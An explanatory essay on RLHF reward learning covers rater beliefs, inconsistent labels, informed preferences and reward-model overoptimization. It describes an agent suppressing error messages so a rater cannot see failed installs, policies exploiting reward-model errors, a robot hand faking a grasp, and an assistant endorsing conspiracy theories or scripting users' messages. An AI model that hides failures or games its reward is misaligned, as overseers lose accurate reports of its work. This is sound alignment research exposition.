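In the main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install a second package. The rater sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. The agent's total score is 1 if it stops after the driver, 11 if the second installation succeeds, and −4 if it fails visibly. If hiding an error subtracts another point, a hidden failure scores −5.

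When the log contains nothing about the second package, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure. If she assigns probability p to a hidden failure, the silent log is worth 1 − 6p to her on average. This is more than −4, the value of an honest error message, whenever p is below 5/6. A rater who has the right preferences and weighs the possibilities sensibly will therefore tend to prefer the silent log even when she is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure, and standard RLHF on her labels will train the agent to suppress errors.

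Suppose the developer knows exactly what the rater believes when she sees each log. The developer can then infer from her labels how much each log is worth to her, averaged over what she thinks may have happened. Lang and colleagues prove that these averages determine the values of the outcomes, up to a constant, only if every change to the rewards would change at least one of the averages.

The installation example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose the rater considers the two cases equally likely. Adding 10 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 10 from the reward for success without it then changes none of the averages, and so none of the labels. A developer with a perfect model of the rater could still learn the altered reward and train the agent to suppress errors.

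In another of their examples, knowing the rater's beliefs is enough to work out the rater's preferences. A silent log means either that an installation succeeded quietly or that the agent never attempted it, and the rater values the log at the average of the two, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each is. Rewards add up over the steps of a task, so comparisons between unambiguous logs determine the value of not attempting the installation. The developer can then calculate the value of a quiet success from the average.

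Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated rater, in four cases where standard RLHF learned the wrong policy. Accounting for the rater's beliefs produced the best policy in three of them. The failure came from the ambiguous example. One of the successes did too, and the researchers attribute that success to luck. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward. But their raters are idealized, because real people do not hold beliefs about every detail of a complex situation.

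Knowing raters' beliefs could also help with the toast. Suppose raters value agreement by g points and accuracy by a points on every prompt, and believe a claim with probability p. To them, the answer that endorses the claim leads by g + a(2p − 1). Take the two kinds of false claim from the earlier example, where 10% of raters endorsed the familiar falsehoods and 60% endorsed the popular misconceptions. If raters give the familiar falsehoods a 10% chance of being true and the misconceptions a 90% chance, the equations are

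g − 0.8a = −2.20

g + 0.8a = 0.405

The solution is a = 1.63 and g = −0.90. Raters value accuracy and slightly dislike agreement for its own sake, and an answer endorsing a false claim should score 2.52 points below the correction. If their confidence in the misconceptions was only 60%, the gap changes little, to 2.72 points. But if raters were equally confident about every claim, the labels would determine only one combination of g and a, and the ambiguity would return. The calculation also assumes that raters care about accuracy equally on both kinds of prompt, and we cannot check this from the labels.

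### Evidence other than labels

The calculation used how confident raters were, which comparison labels do not record. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who knows only what people do, so it does not rule out using such evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann also give an example in which other evidence helps.

Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could inspect her reasoning could infer her goal from whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but they would have to make assumptions about what the parts of her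 reasoning mean.

Watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand would also help. The equivalent for the toast is to tell raters that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon, make sure they believe it, and ask them to compare the two answers again. If they have a settled preference, 60% should still choose the endorsing answer under the agreement reading, but only 40% under the misjudgment reading. The test works only if the information changes what raters believe without changing what they want.

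## How a preference can become an error when the rater reflects

Telling raters the truth about the Great Wall and asking them to choose again can reveal their original preference only if they had one. Some raters may have had no view on whether a wedding toast should be accurate until they saw the two answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, discussed in the previous section, is about preferences that exist but can't be inferred from behaviour alone. A rater with no settled preference poses a different problem, because there is no preference to infer. In that case v, the lead that raters' actual wishes would give the endorsing answer, has no single value, because it depends on how and when someone asks.

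Reflection also blurs the boundary between preference and error. If a rater would no longer stand by her choice after thinking about it, the choice starts to look like an error, even though the label hasn't changed.

### Answers without opinions and opinions formed on the spot

Survey researchers found this problem decades before RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this research to RLHF and argue that many labels may not record preferences at all. They note that answers shift a great deal when a survey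 adds a "don't know" option, which raters lack when they must pick one of two answers.

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in 1995. People often have relevant concerns but no ready-made ranking of the options, so when asked, they construct a preference from whatever considerations come to mind. That preference can depend on how the question is asked. Some people choose A over B but give B the higher score when asked to score each. People also respond differently to equivalent descriptions, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

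Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can affect a reward model differently. Suppose 70% of raters have settled views about the toast and choose the correction 60% of the time. Their choices alone would give the correction a lead of 0.405 points. If the other 30% have no view and choose at random, the correction wins 57% of all comparisons and its lead shrinks to 0.28 points, much as it would if those raters had clicked carelessly.

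Suppose instead that the other 30% care about both warmth and accuracy, and go by whichever the instructions mention first. If accuracy comes first, the correction wins 72% of the time and leads by 0.94 points. If warmth comes first, it wins 42% of the time and trails by 0.32. The order of the instructions changes which response gets the higher reward, even though the raters are the same and none of them has missed, misread or misjudged anything.

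A developer could still treat variable choices as a kind of preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. The Bradley–Terry model would score A 1.10 points above B. They object that the model treats a rater who has no preference the same as one whose choices follow the wording or the order of the answers. The 75% also depends on which contexts the developer happened to use.

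### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two datasets of scores on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, the source of the earlier exchange about South Africa's president, users scored answers from language models. In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful a prompt was. The researchers used a model that represents sentences as vectors to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts within a single rater's scores.

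By this measure, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (20%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (36%) were inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated a rate for each person, and the median was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. They conclude that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater and not caused by a few unreliable ones.

The PRISM median is hard to interpret. It is far above the overall rate of 20% and much closer to the 54.9% from a robustness check. That check used the same similarity threshold but had 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and the researchers do not explain why the counts differ so much.

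A more serious problem is that they matched pairs by prompt, and PRISM users could score several models' answers to the same prompt. A user who gave 90 to the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa and 10 to the one naming Jacob Zuma would be judging sensibly, but the pair could count as inconsistent. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. The 56.4% may therefore reflect differences between answers as much as unstable preferences.

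The researchers then applied a much stricter test. They kept only the inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same, which left 44. The scores in these pairs differed by between 15 and 90 points, and by 35 on average. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the pairs by asking what could explain each difference:

- They classed 25 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes. One user said "Hello", received a standard greeting, and scored the same exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
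- They classed 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. A user who asked whether Kanye West is a good role model scored the same noncommittal answer 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.
- They classed four (9%) as measurement artifacts, meaning failures of the rating process. In one case the model merely repeated the user's message, and the user scored this 1 on one occasion and 47 on another.
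- They classed one (2%) as a genuine preference that had not yet settled. The user scored an answer agreeing with a political statement 63 and 85.

These percentages cover only 44 cases, which the researchers selected because they were contradictions. As the researchers acknowledge, the percentages can't be used to estimate what share of all PRISM scores are non-attitudes. The researchers also sorted the contradictions themselves, using type of content as one criterion. They classified all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. This result is partly due to the criteria, because the researchers could not think of a preference anyone might have about a greeting.

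Some borderline ratings may not fit the three-way diagnosis. The user who scored a greeting 10 and then 100 may have liked the greeting and misunderstood the scale, in which case the score of 10 is a rater error. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out confusion about the scale in such cases. But if the user had no preference, there was none to misreport, so the 10 is neither a preference nor an error in the usual sense.

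Testing raters for consistency would not separate preferences from errors either. A rater who has long believed that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will choose the answer that says so every time and pass any test that repeats items. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar point about instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply that reading with perfect consistency.

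### When the wording changes, and when the raters change

PluriHarms contained no repeated items, so the researchers compared prompts that made the same request in different words. They found three such pairs of prompts, which had 281 pairs of scores in total. The scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those pairs. One rater gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but gave 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

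The averages for each pair of prompts are more informative for anyone training a reward model. For two prompts about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the shifts in opposite directions almost cancelled, leaving averages of 48.2 and 49.3. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters shifted by that much, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Collecting more scores would average out the shifts on the app prompts, but the gap of about 15 points between the reactor prompts would remain.

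The reactor prompts may not be equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximizing power. One researcher judged the pairs, and the paper acknowledges that any difference in wording could be meaningful. The researchers also surveyed 15 people, two of whom gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

The paper's most striking result comes from leaving out inconsistent raters. For this, the researchers used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the harm prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation they would expect from grouping the same rater's scores at random. A ratio near 1 means the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied.

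Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts as more harmful by 13.2 points on average, and a rater's ratio correlated with their average harm score at −0.65. Excluding the high-ratio raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters, similar to the small groups that label much RLHF data. In their appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when all five raters came from the consistent half and for 11 when all five came from the inconsistent half, but they do not say how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

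Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable judgments push the data towards permissiveness. But their ratio compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, some much worse than others, so it doesn't measure whether a rater contradicts herself. A rater who gives every prompt about self-harm a score of 95 will have a low ratio. One who distinguishes a request for safety advice from a request for methods will have a higher ratio, and probably a lower average score. The 18.6% therefore shows that harm verdicts depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the excluded raters lacked real preferences or that the new verdicts are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model.

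They also answer several objections, including that inattention might explain most of the contradictions. They reply that contradictions persist among raters who pass attention checks, and that wording and content affect how often contradictions occur. They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the theme-based ratio, so a developer could not use these traits to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

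Another objection is that richer statistical models, with separate terms for each rater and each item, could absorb the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that a developer should discard a non-attitude, ask again about a constructed preference, and fix the task that produced an artifact. One noise term does not distinguish these cases. Their argument seems right, although they had difficulty sorting 44 pairs, which suggests that developers would often not know which remedy to use.

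They answer the objection that such checks cost too much by noting that repeating about 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Their answer to the objection that the problem is small in practice is weaker. They agree that its prevalence and its effect on trained models are open questions, and that many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably rest on stable preferences.

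### Approval now and regret later

A rater can also have a definite preference when she clicks and later give it up. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions do not fit her values.

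Transcripts seldom reveal what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these outcomes, using Claude models to classify conversations. For example, an assistant that confirms a user's theory of persecution could distort the user's beliefs. An assistant that declares a partner "toxic" could replace the user's own judgment, and one that scripts every message to that partner could lead the user to act out of character. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

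To find out whether users liked such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than rated conversations did on average. This was true in every subject area.

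When the conversation contained signs that the distortion had happened, ratings depended on its type. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they seemed to have made judgments or taken actions that did not fit their values. In one group of about 50 cases from the December sample, users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately, with typical phrases such as "it wasn't me".

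The researchers did not follow the same people over time, so these results do not show that people approved first and regretted it later. The researchers often identified misaligned actions by expressions of regret, so low ratings in those conversations are unsurprising. Ratings also apply to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues offer two readings of the high approval rates. The ratings may capture a short-term preference that conflicts with users' long-term interests. Training on them would then teach a model to give people what they will later regret. Or people may want to defer to someone else's judgment, and would still want to after thinking about it. A thumbs up for a scripted breakup message is a kind of error on the first reading, but an accurate report of what the user wants on the second.

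The evidence for regret is not enough to decide between them. Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of the December conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. The researchers consider this a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the assistant. But people can defer without regret, and the researchers do not treat deference as disempowering in itself. A person who asks a trusted friend what to write, and is glad of the help, is not disempowered by their definition.

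They also tested whether a preference model, another name for a reward model, encourages disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into giving them, drew 32 answers to each prompt from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had another Claude model judge which were disempowering. For example, if a user asked the assistant to settle a moral question, a direct verdict would count as disempowering, but helping the user consult her own values would not. They then applied best-of-n selection using a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

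Stronger selection hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. For comparison, the researchers simulated one selector that always avoided disempowering answers and another that always picked them. The real preference model behaved like neither, so the approval visible in the thumbs data had not become a strong bias in this model, but the model had not learned to discourage disempowering answers either. The prompts were unrealistic, and the judge sometimes rated answers differently when there was no apparent difference between them, so Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than the one they measured.

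### What would a fully informed rater want?

The users who adopted false beliefs are a problem for any standard based on what people would stand by. Some of them ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most still believed the theories when the conversation ended. If asked whether they stood by their approval, they would presumably have said yes.

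Philosophers have proposed judging a person's desires by what the person would want with full information. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information. A desire that would fade in this process is in some sense mistaken, even if the person feels it strongly.

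In 1986 Peter Railton proposed a different version, which asks what a person would, if fully informed, want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He does not know that he is dehydrated or that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie, who is not thirsty himself, would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

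The two versions can give different answers about the toast. Brandt's test is whether the groom's wish for the line about the Moon would survive a vivid awareness that the line is false, and it might not. Railton's test is what an informed groom would want for a groom who still believes the line. The informed groom might want him corrected, or might want him to enjoy the evening and find out later.

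David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody can have all the information such accounts require. To compare two ways of living, the informed person must know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences exclude one another. Part of the experience of a sheltered life is not knowing the alternatives, so a person who already knows them cannot fully have that experience. The toast involves a small version of this problem, because the groom cannot deliver the line with complete sincerity while knowing it is false. If he tries it each way in turn, the first experience may colour the second.

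Connie Rosati raised a related worry in 1995. Someone who had absorbed all that information and experience might be so different from the original person that her wishes would carry no special authority for that person. A rater who spends years as a fact-checker will probably want the correction, but it is unclear whether those years revealed what she already wanted or changed what she wants.

Economists had a similar argument about attempts to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. Critics and defenders call this preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that it pictures each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that causes the mistakes. The economist's task is then to discover what the inner agent wants. They object that advocates assume the inner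 agent's rationality and never describe its psychology.

A well-known experiment on coffee mugs illustrates the problem. Students who owned a mug and could sell it valued it at a median of $7.12. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12, although both groups faced the same outcomes. Having just received a mug seems a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the gap looks irrational. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no fact about what the inner agent would pay.

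In another experiment they describe, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The time of the choice is no reason to prefer a chocolate bar to an apple next week, but that doesn't mean the choice after lunch was correct.

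If Infante and colleagues are right, some RLHF comparisons have no correct value of b, the amount that misjudgment adds to an answer's lead, because removing the error presupposes that a preference would remain.

Infante and colleagues acknowledge some of the limits of their critique. Energy companies sometimes sell the same product at different prices, with tariffs so complicated that many customers fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to call this a mistake, because prices rank the options objectively and customers surely prefer to pay less. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Hausman as a supporter of purification, though they acknowledge in their reply to his comments, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticize.

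Defenders of purification usually deny that they need an inner rational agent. An economist can correct one false belief without assuming the person is otherwise perfectly rational. A true preference may also depend on context, so the groom could sincerely want charm in a toast and accuracy in a news article. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes theories based on people's actual, informed and ideal preferences. It defends the informed version against five objections, including the one about inner agents and the one that nobody could reconstruct the preferences in practice.

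The informed version seems the most useful of the three for RLHF, because a developer can give raters a particular fact and see how they respond. Its weakness is that the developer must decide which facts to give, how to present them and when to ask.

### One toast and three kinds of reflection

Suppose the groom himself is the rater. The assistant offers him two versions of the toast, and he picks the one with the line about seeing the Great Wall from the Moon over the one that corrects the claim. He could reconsider this choice in at least three ways.

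In the first, a friend tells him that the Wall is not visible from the Moon. He decides that the line doesn't need to be accurate for a wedding, and he keeps it. By this standard his original choice was a preference, even though he held a false belief when he made it, because the belief didn't affect the choice.

In the second, he puts the toast away for a week. When he reads it again, it bothers him that he is comparing his marriage to something that isn't true, and he switches to the corrected version. He has learned no new fact since his friend told him about the Wall, but he now gives accuracy more weight. By this standard the original choice was an error.

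In the third, he has used the original line at the wedding. The guests laughed, his wife was delighted, and he is glad he did not change it. This verdict draws on the most experience of the three, but it also depends on luck. If his father-in-law had been an astronomer and had corrected him in front of everyone, he might have wished he had used the other version, even though his choice would have been no more or less sensible.

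All three are reasonable ways to find out what he would stand by. Later verdicts are not necessarily better than earlier ones, and he could reach different conclusions if the three came in a different order. Besides supplying a fact, the friend's correction may turn his attention to accuracy when he would otherwise have thought of his wife.

The same disagreement can occur across a whole group of raters. In the toast example, 60% of raters chose the endorsing answer. Suppose that three similar groups make the same comparison, each after one kind of reflection. With invented results, the rater error in the original labels would be:

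| Reflection before choosing | Share choosing the endorsing answer | Its lead in points | Error in the original lead of 0.405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the fact | 45% | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| Learning the fact and waiting a week | 35% | −0.62 | 1.02 |
| Having given such a toast | 50% | 0 | 0.41 |

The labels, the raters' first beliefs and the reward model are the same in each row, but the amount of error varies by a factor of 2.5 because the reference standard differs. A developer who attributes a share of a failure to rater error has therefore already chosen a kind of reflection as the standard, perhaps without noticing.

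In other cases the choice of standard makes no difference. Suppose the groom is a teacher who wants help with a lesson about the Moon, and he again picks the answer that endorses the claim. He would want the correction if someone told him the fact, if he knew it and had a week to think, or if a pupil looked it up and corrected him in class, so his pick was an error by all three standards. As with the energy tariffs, the ranking of the answers follows from his purpose and does not depend on his mood or the wording of the question. The same was true of the evaluators who mistook the robot hand's staged grasp for a real one, because no amount of reflection would have made them want a robot that only appeared to hold things.

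It seems fair to call a choice a plain error if the rater rejects it after several reasonable kinds of reflection, whatever their order or wording. At least one of them must include the relevant facts, because the users who believed conspiracy theories could have thought for a month and acted on their beliefs without changing their minds. Who guides the reflection also matters, since experiments have found that an AI assistant's answers can alter people's judgments.

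By this test, the labels in the table contain some clear errors. All three groups score the endorsing answer at least 0.4 points lower than the original raters did. But the groups do not all agree that the correction should score higher, because the raters who had given such a toast were evenly split.

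## How optimization exploits the reward model's extrapolations

Every rater in the toast examples so far compared the same two answers. A policy in training can write toasts that no rater has seen, and the reward model will score those too.

Developers usually have raters compare answers from an early policy, such as the supervised fine-tuned model. After enough optimization, the policy may produce few answers like the ones raters compared. The reward model's scores for the new answers then depend on how it generalizes from the raters' earlier judgments.

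Suppose raters compare toasts that contain up to three phrases of praise for the user's line about the Moon. Each phrase adds 0.3 points to an answer's lead. Correcting the claim adds 1.39 points, because raters choose the correction 80% of the time when the praise is equal. The reward model learns both numbers exactly and adds another 0.3 points for every phrase beyond the third. A correction can hold about three phrases of praise before it contradicts itself, so the best correction scores 2.29. An endorsement can hold ten, so it can score 3.0. The reward model therefore predicts that 67% of raters would choose the endorsement over the correction. Most raters might find an endorsement with that much praise absurd, but they never compared answers with more than three phrases.

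No rater made a mistake in this example, and the raters clearly prefer corrections. The failure still depends on what they like, since the reward model overrated heavy praise only because the raters had favored light praise in their labels.

### Why the highest scores are too high

Even without extrapolation, choosing the highest score favours answers that the reward model overrates. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's worth.

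Suppose a reward model's score for an answer is the answer's quality by the reference standard plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. If a developer draws 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages 2.50, with 1.25 from quality and 1.25 from error. With 1,000 draws, the highest score averages 4.58, and on average half of it is still error.

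In this example, the quality of the chosen answer is lower than its score predicts, but it keeps rising with harder optimization, from 1.25 to 2.29. Overoptimization in the strict sense, where harder optimization lowers quality, requires a different kind of error.

### Measuring the decline with a "gold" reward model

Tracking quality through a long training run would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the language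 model's answers with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting model. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so drawing 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of about 2.4. Two simple formulas fitted the results, with a and b as coefficients that depend on the proxy:

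best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The starting model's score is zero by definition. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the peak is where log d = a/b − 1.

| Method | Peak at d = | Gold score at the peak | Back to the starting score at d = |
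|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | a/(2b) | a²/(4b) | a/b |
| Reinforcement learning | e^(a/b − 1) | b·e^(a/b − 1) | e^(a/b) |

(A caption in the paper's appendix gives a/(2b) as the maximum score for best-of-n, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With invented coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws, and the gain is gone by d = 5. Halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The peak for reinforcement learning is far more sensitive to b. With a = 1, halving b from 0.4 to 0.2 moves it from about d = 4.5 to about d = 55. Distance alone is not a fair comparison of the two methods, though, because reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

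The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it still predicted the results at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, and more labels also reduced overoptimization. Larger policies did not exploit the proxy more. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, so it limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

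Gao and colleagues attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the example with 16 draws, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's score, and they link this shortfall to a. If the noise is normally distributed, it cannot explain a decline in the gold score. They expect the decline, governed by b, to come mainly from answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are always better within the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

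### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is right by definition, so its labels contain no errors. The experiment therefore separates overoptimization from rater error by assumption, and cannot show that the two would be separate with human raters. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They note that a mismatch between labels and what people intend is another source of overoptimization, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

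A riddle in the paper's appendix shows what it means to treat the gold model's score as correct. When a very small proxy picked the best of 10 answers to "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it picked "A sponge". From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. By that standard, the strongest optimization produced the best answer in the sample, although anyone who knows the riddle would choose the sponge.

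An earlier project trained the gold model on human comparisons, so any errors it learned from those raters became part of the reference standard. If it had learned to favour agreement with claims about the Great Wall, a proxy that favoured corrections would have counted as wrong. Comparing the gold and proxy models also can't reveal errors they share, and Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real raters.

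### How much optimization the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how a and b depend on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the best gain that a developer can achieve. In their theoretical model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in quality satisfies

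gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. If pM is 100,000, the second term is 12.2, and allowing the policy a divergence above 12.2 cannot raise this limit. The limit is then 4.9 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it to only 5.4.

The reward model in the proof gives each answer its expected quality given the labels, so an answer that nobody compared with another receives the average score. On average, answers optimized against such a reward model are as good as their scores. With limited data, quality then stops improving but doesn't fall. On this account, quality declines only if the reward model gives high scores to answers it has no good evidence about. A real reward model can't easily avoid this, because it is useful only if it generalizes to new answers, and nobody knows the true distribution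 of quality in advance.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with √(log M), which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Growth with log M fitted almost as well, and that proxy's data are not enough to tell the two apart. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, so the main finding, that returns are slow, seems secure. They have not tested it with human labels.

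### Equally accurate reward models, different outcomes

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons on which it agrees with the labels. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss on held-out labels would withstand optimization equally well, and found weak evidence for this. Later work suggests that reward models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they withstand optimization.

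Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. The researchers optimized policies against each proxy and measured the improvement in gold score as a fraction of the improvement from optimizing against the gold model directly. A proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation with this fraction of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies of similar accuracy could produce different results. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell under strong selection, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

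One reason is that accuracy is an average over ordinary answers, while optimization selects extreme ones. In an invented case, a reward model ranks every answer correctly except one in a thousand, a gushing endorsement that it scores above everything else. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, compared with 75% for the reward model in the earlier example. Best-of-16 returns a gushing endorsement only 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. At best-of-1,000, the less accurate reward model is the better choice, because its errors are frequent but moderate.

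Better tests of the reward model can help somewhat. When Wen, Lou and colleagues built test sets from answers of different quality, the reward model's accuracy best predicted the results of PPO if the preferred answer in each pair ranked high by the gold standard. This makes sense, since a strongly optimized policy produces mostly high-ranking answers. Testing on answers sampled from the policy's starting model did not consistently improve the predictions, perhaps because the policy soon stops producing such answers during optimization.

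### When rare errors are very large

The KL penalty should protect against rare errors, because it becomes large when training makes a rare answer common. Whether it does depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose the share of the starting model's answers that are overrated by more than s points is 1/s². One answer in 10,000 is overrated by more than 100 points, and one in 100 million by more than 10,000. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that its extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Now let a policy give answers from the one-in-100-million group 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average reward rises by about 100 points or more. Its KL divergence from the starting model is

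0.01 × ln(0.01/0.00000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.13

The penalty is this divergence divided by the optimization strength β, so at β = 1 it subtracts only 0.13 points from a gain of at least 100. The other 99% of the policy's answers are no better than before. The policy could move to even rarer and more overrated answers, raising its reward without limit while its divergence shrank towards zero. This failure is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

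If the share of answers overrated by more than s points instead falls as e^(−s), the same change in behaviour requires a divergence of about 100, which cancels the gain. Normally distributed errors would require an even larger one. With the penalty divided by β, the exact solution weights each answer by e^(β × reward). When the tail is heavy, the weighted probabilities add up to infinity at any positive β, so no optimal policy exists.

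Best-of-n fails less noticeably. If answer quality is normally distributed and the reward model's error is independent and heavy-tailed, the selected answer's quality rises at first as n grows, then falls back to the average, because the highest score is increasingly due to error alone.

Real reward models give finite scores, so none has a heavy tail all the way to infinity. What matters in practice is how their errors behave over the range that optimization can reach. A thousand random draws will almost never include a one-in-100-million answer, but reinforcement learning may reach one in small steps if each step raises the score, as each extra phrase of praise does in the toast example.

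### Retraining as the policy moves

If reward models fail because the policy moves away from their training data, developers can collect new labels on its current answers. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round and the same coefficients throughout. The final gold score is then b·d·log k higher than with a single round. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4.5, using two rounds would raise the gold score from about 1.8 to 3.0. Retraining doesn't reduce the shortfall due to a or correct errors that the raters repeat, as Ziegler and colleagues found when their summarizer kept copying sentences through 19 rounds of retraining.

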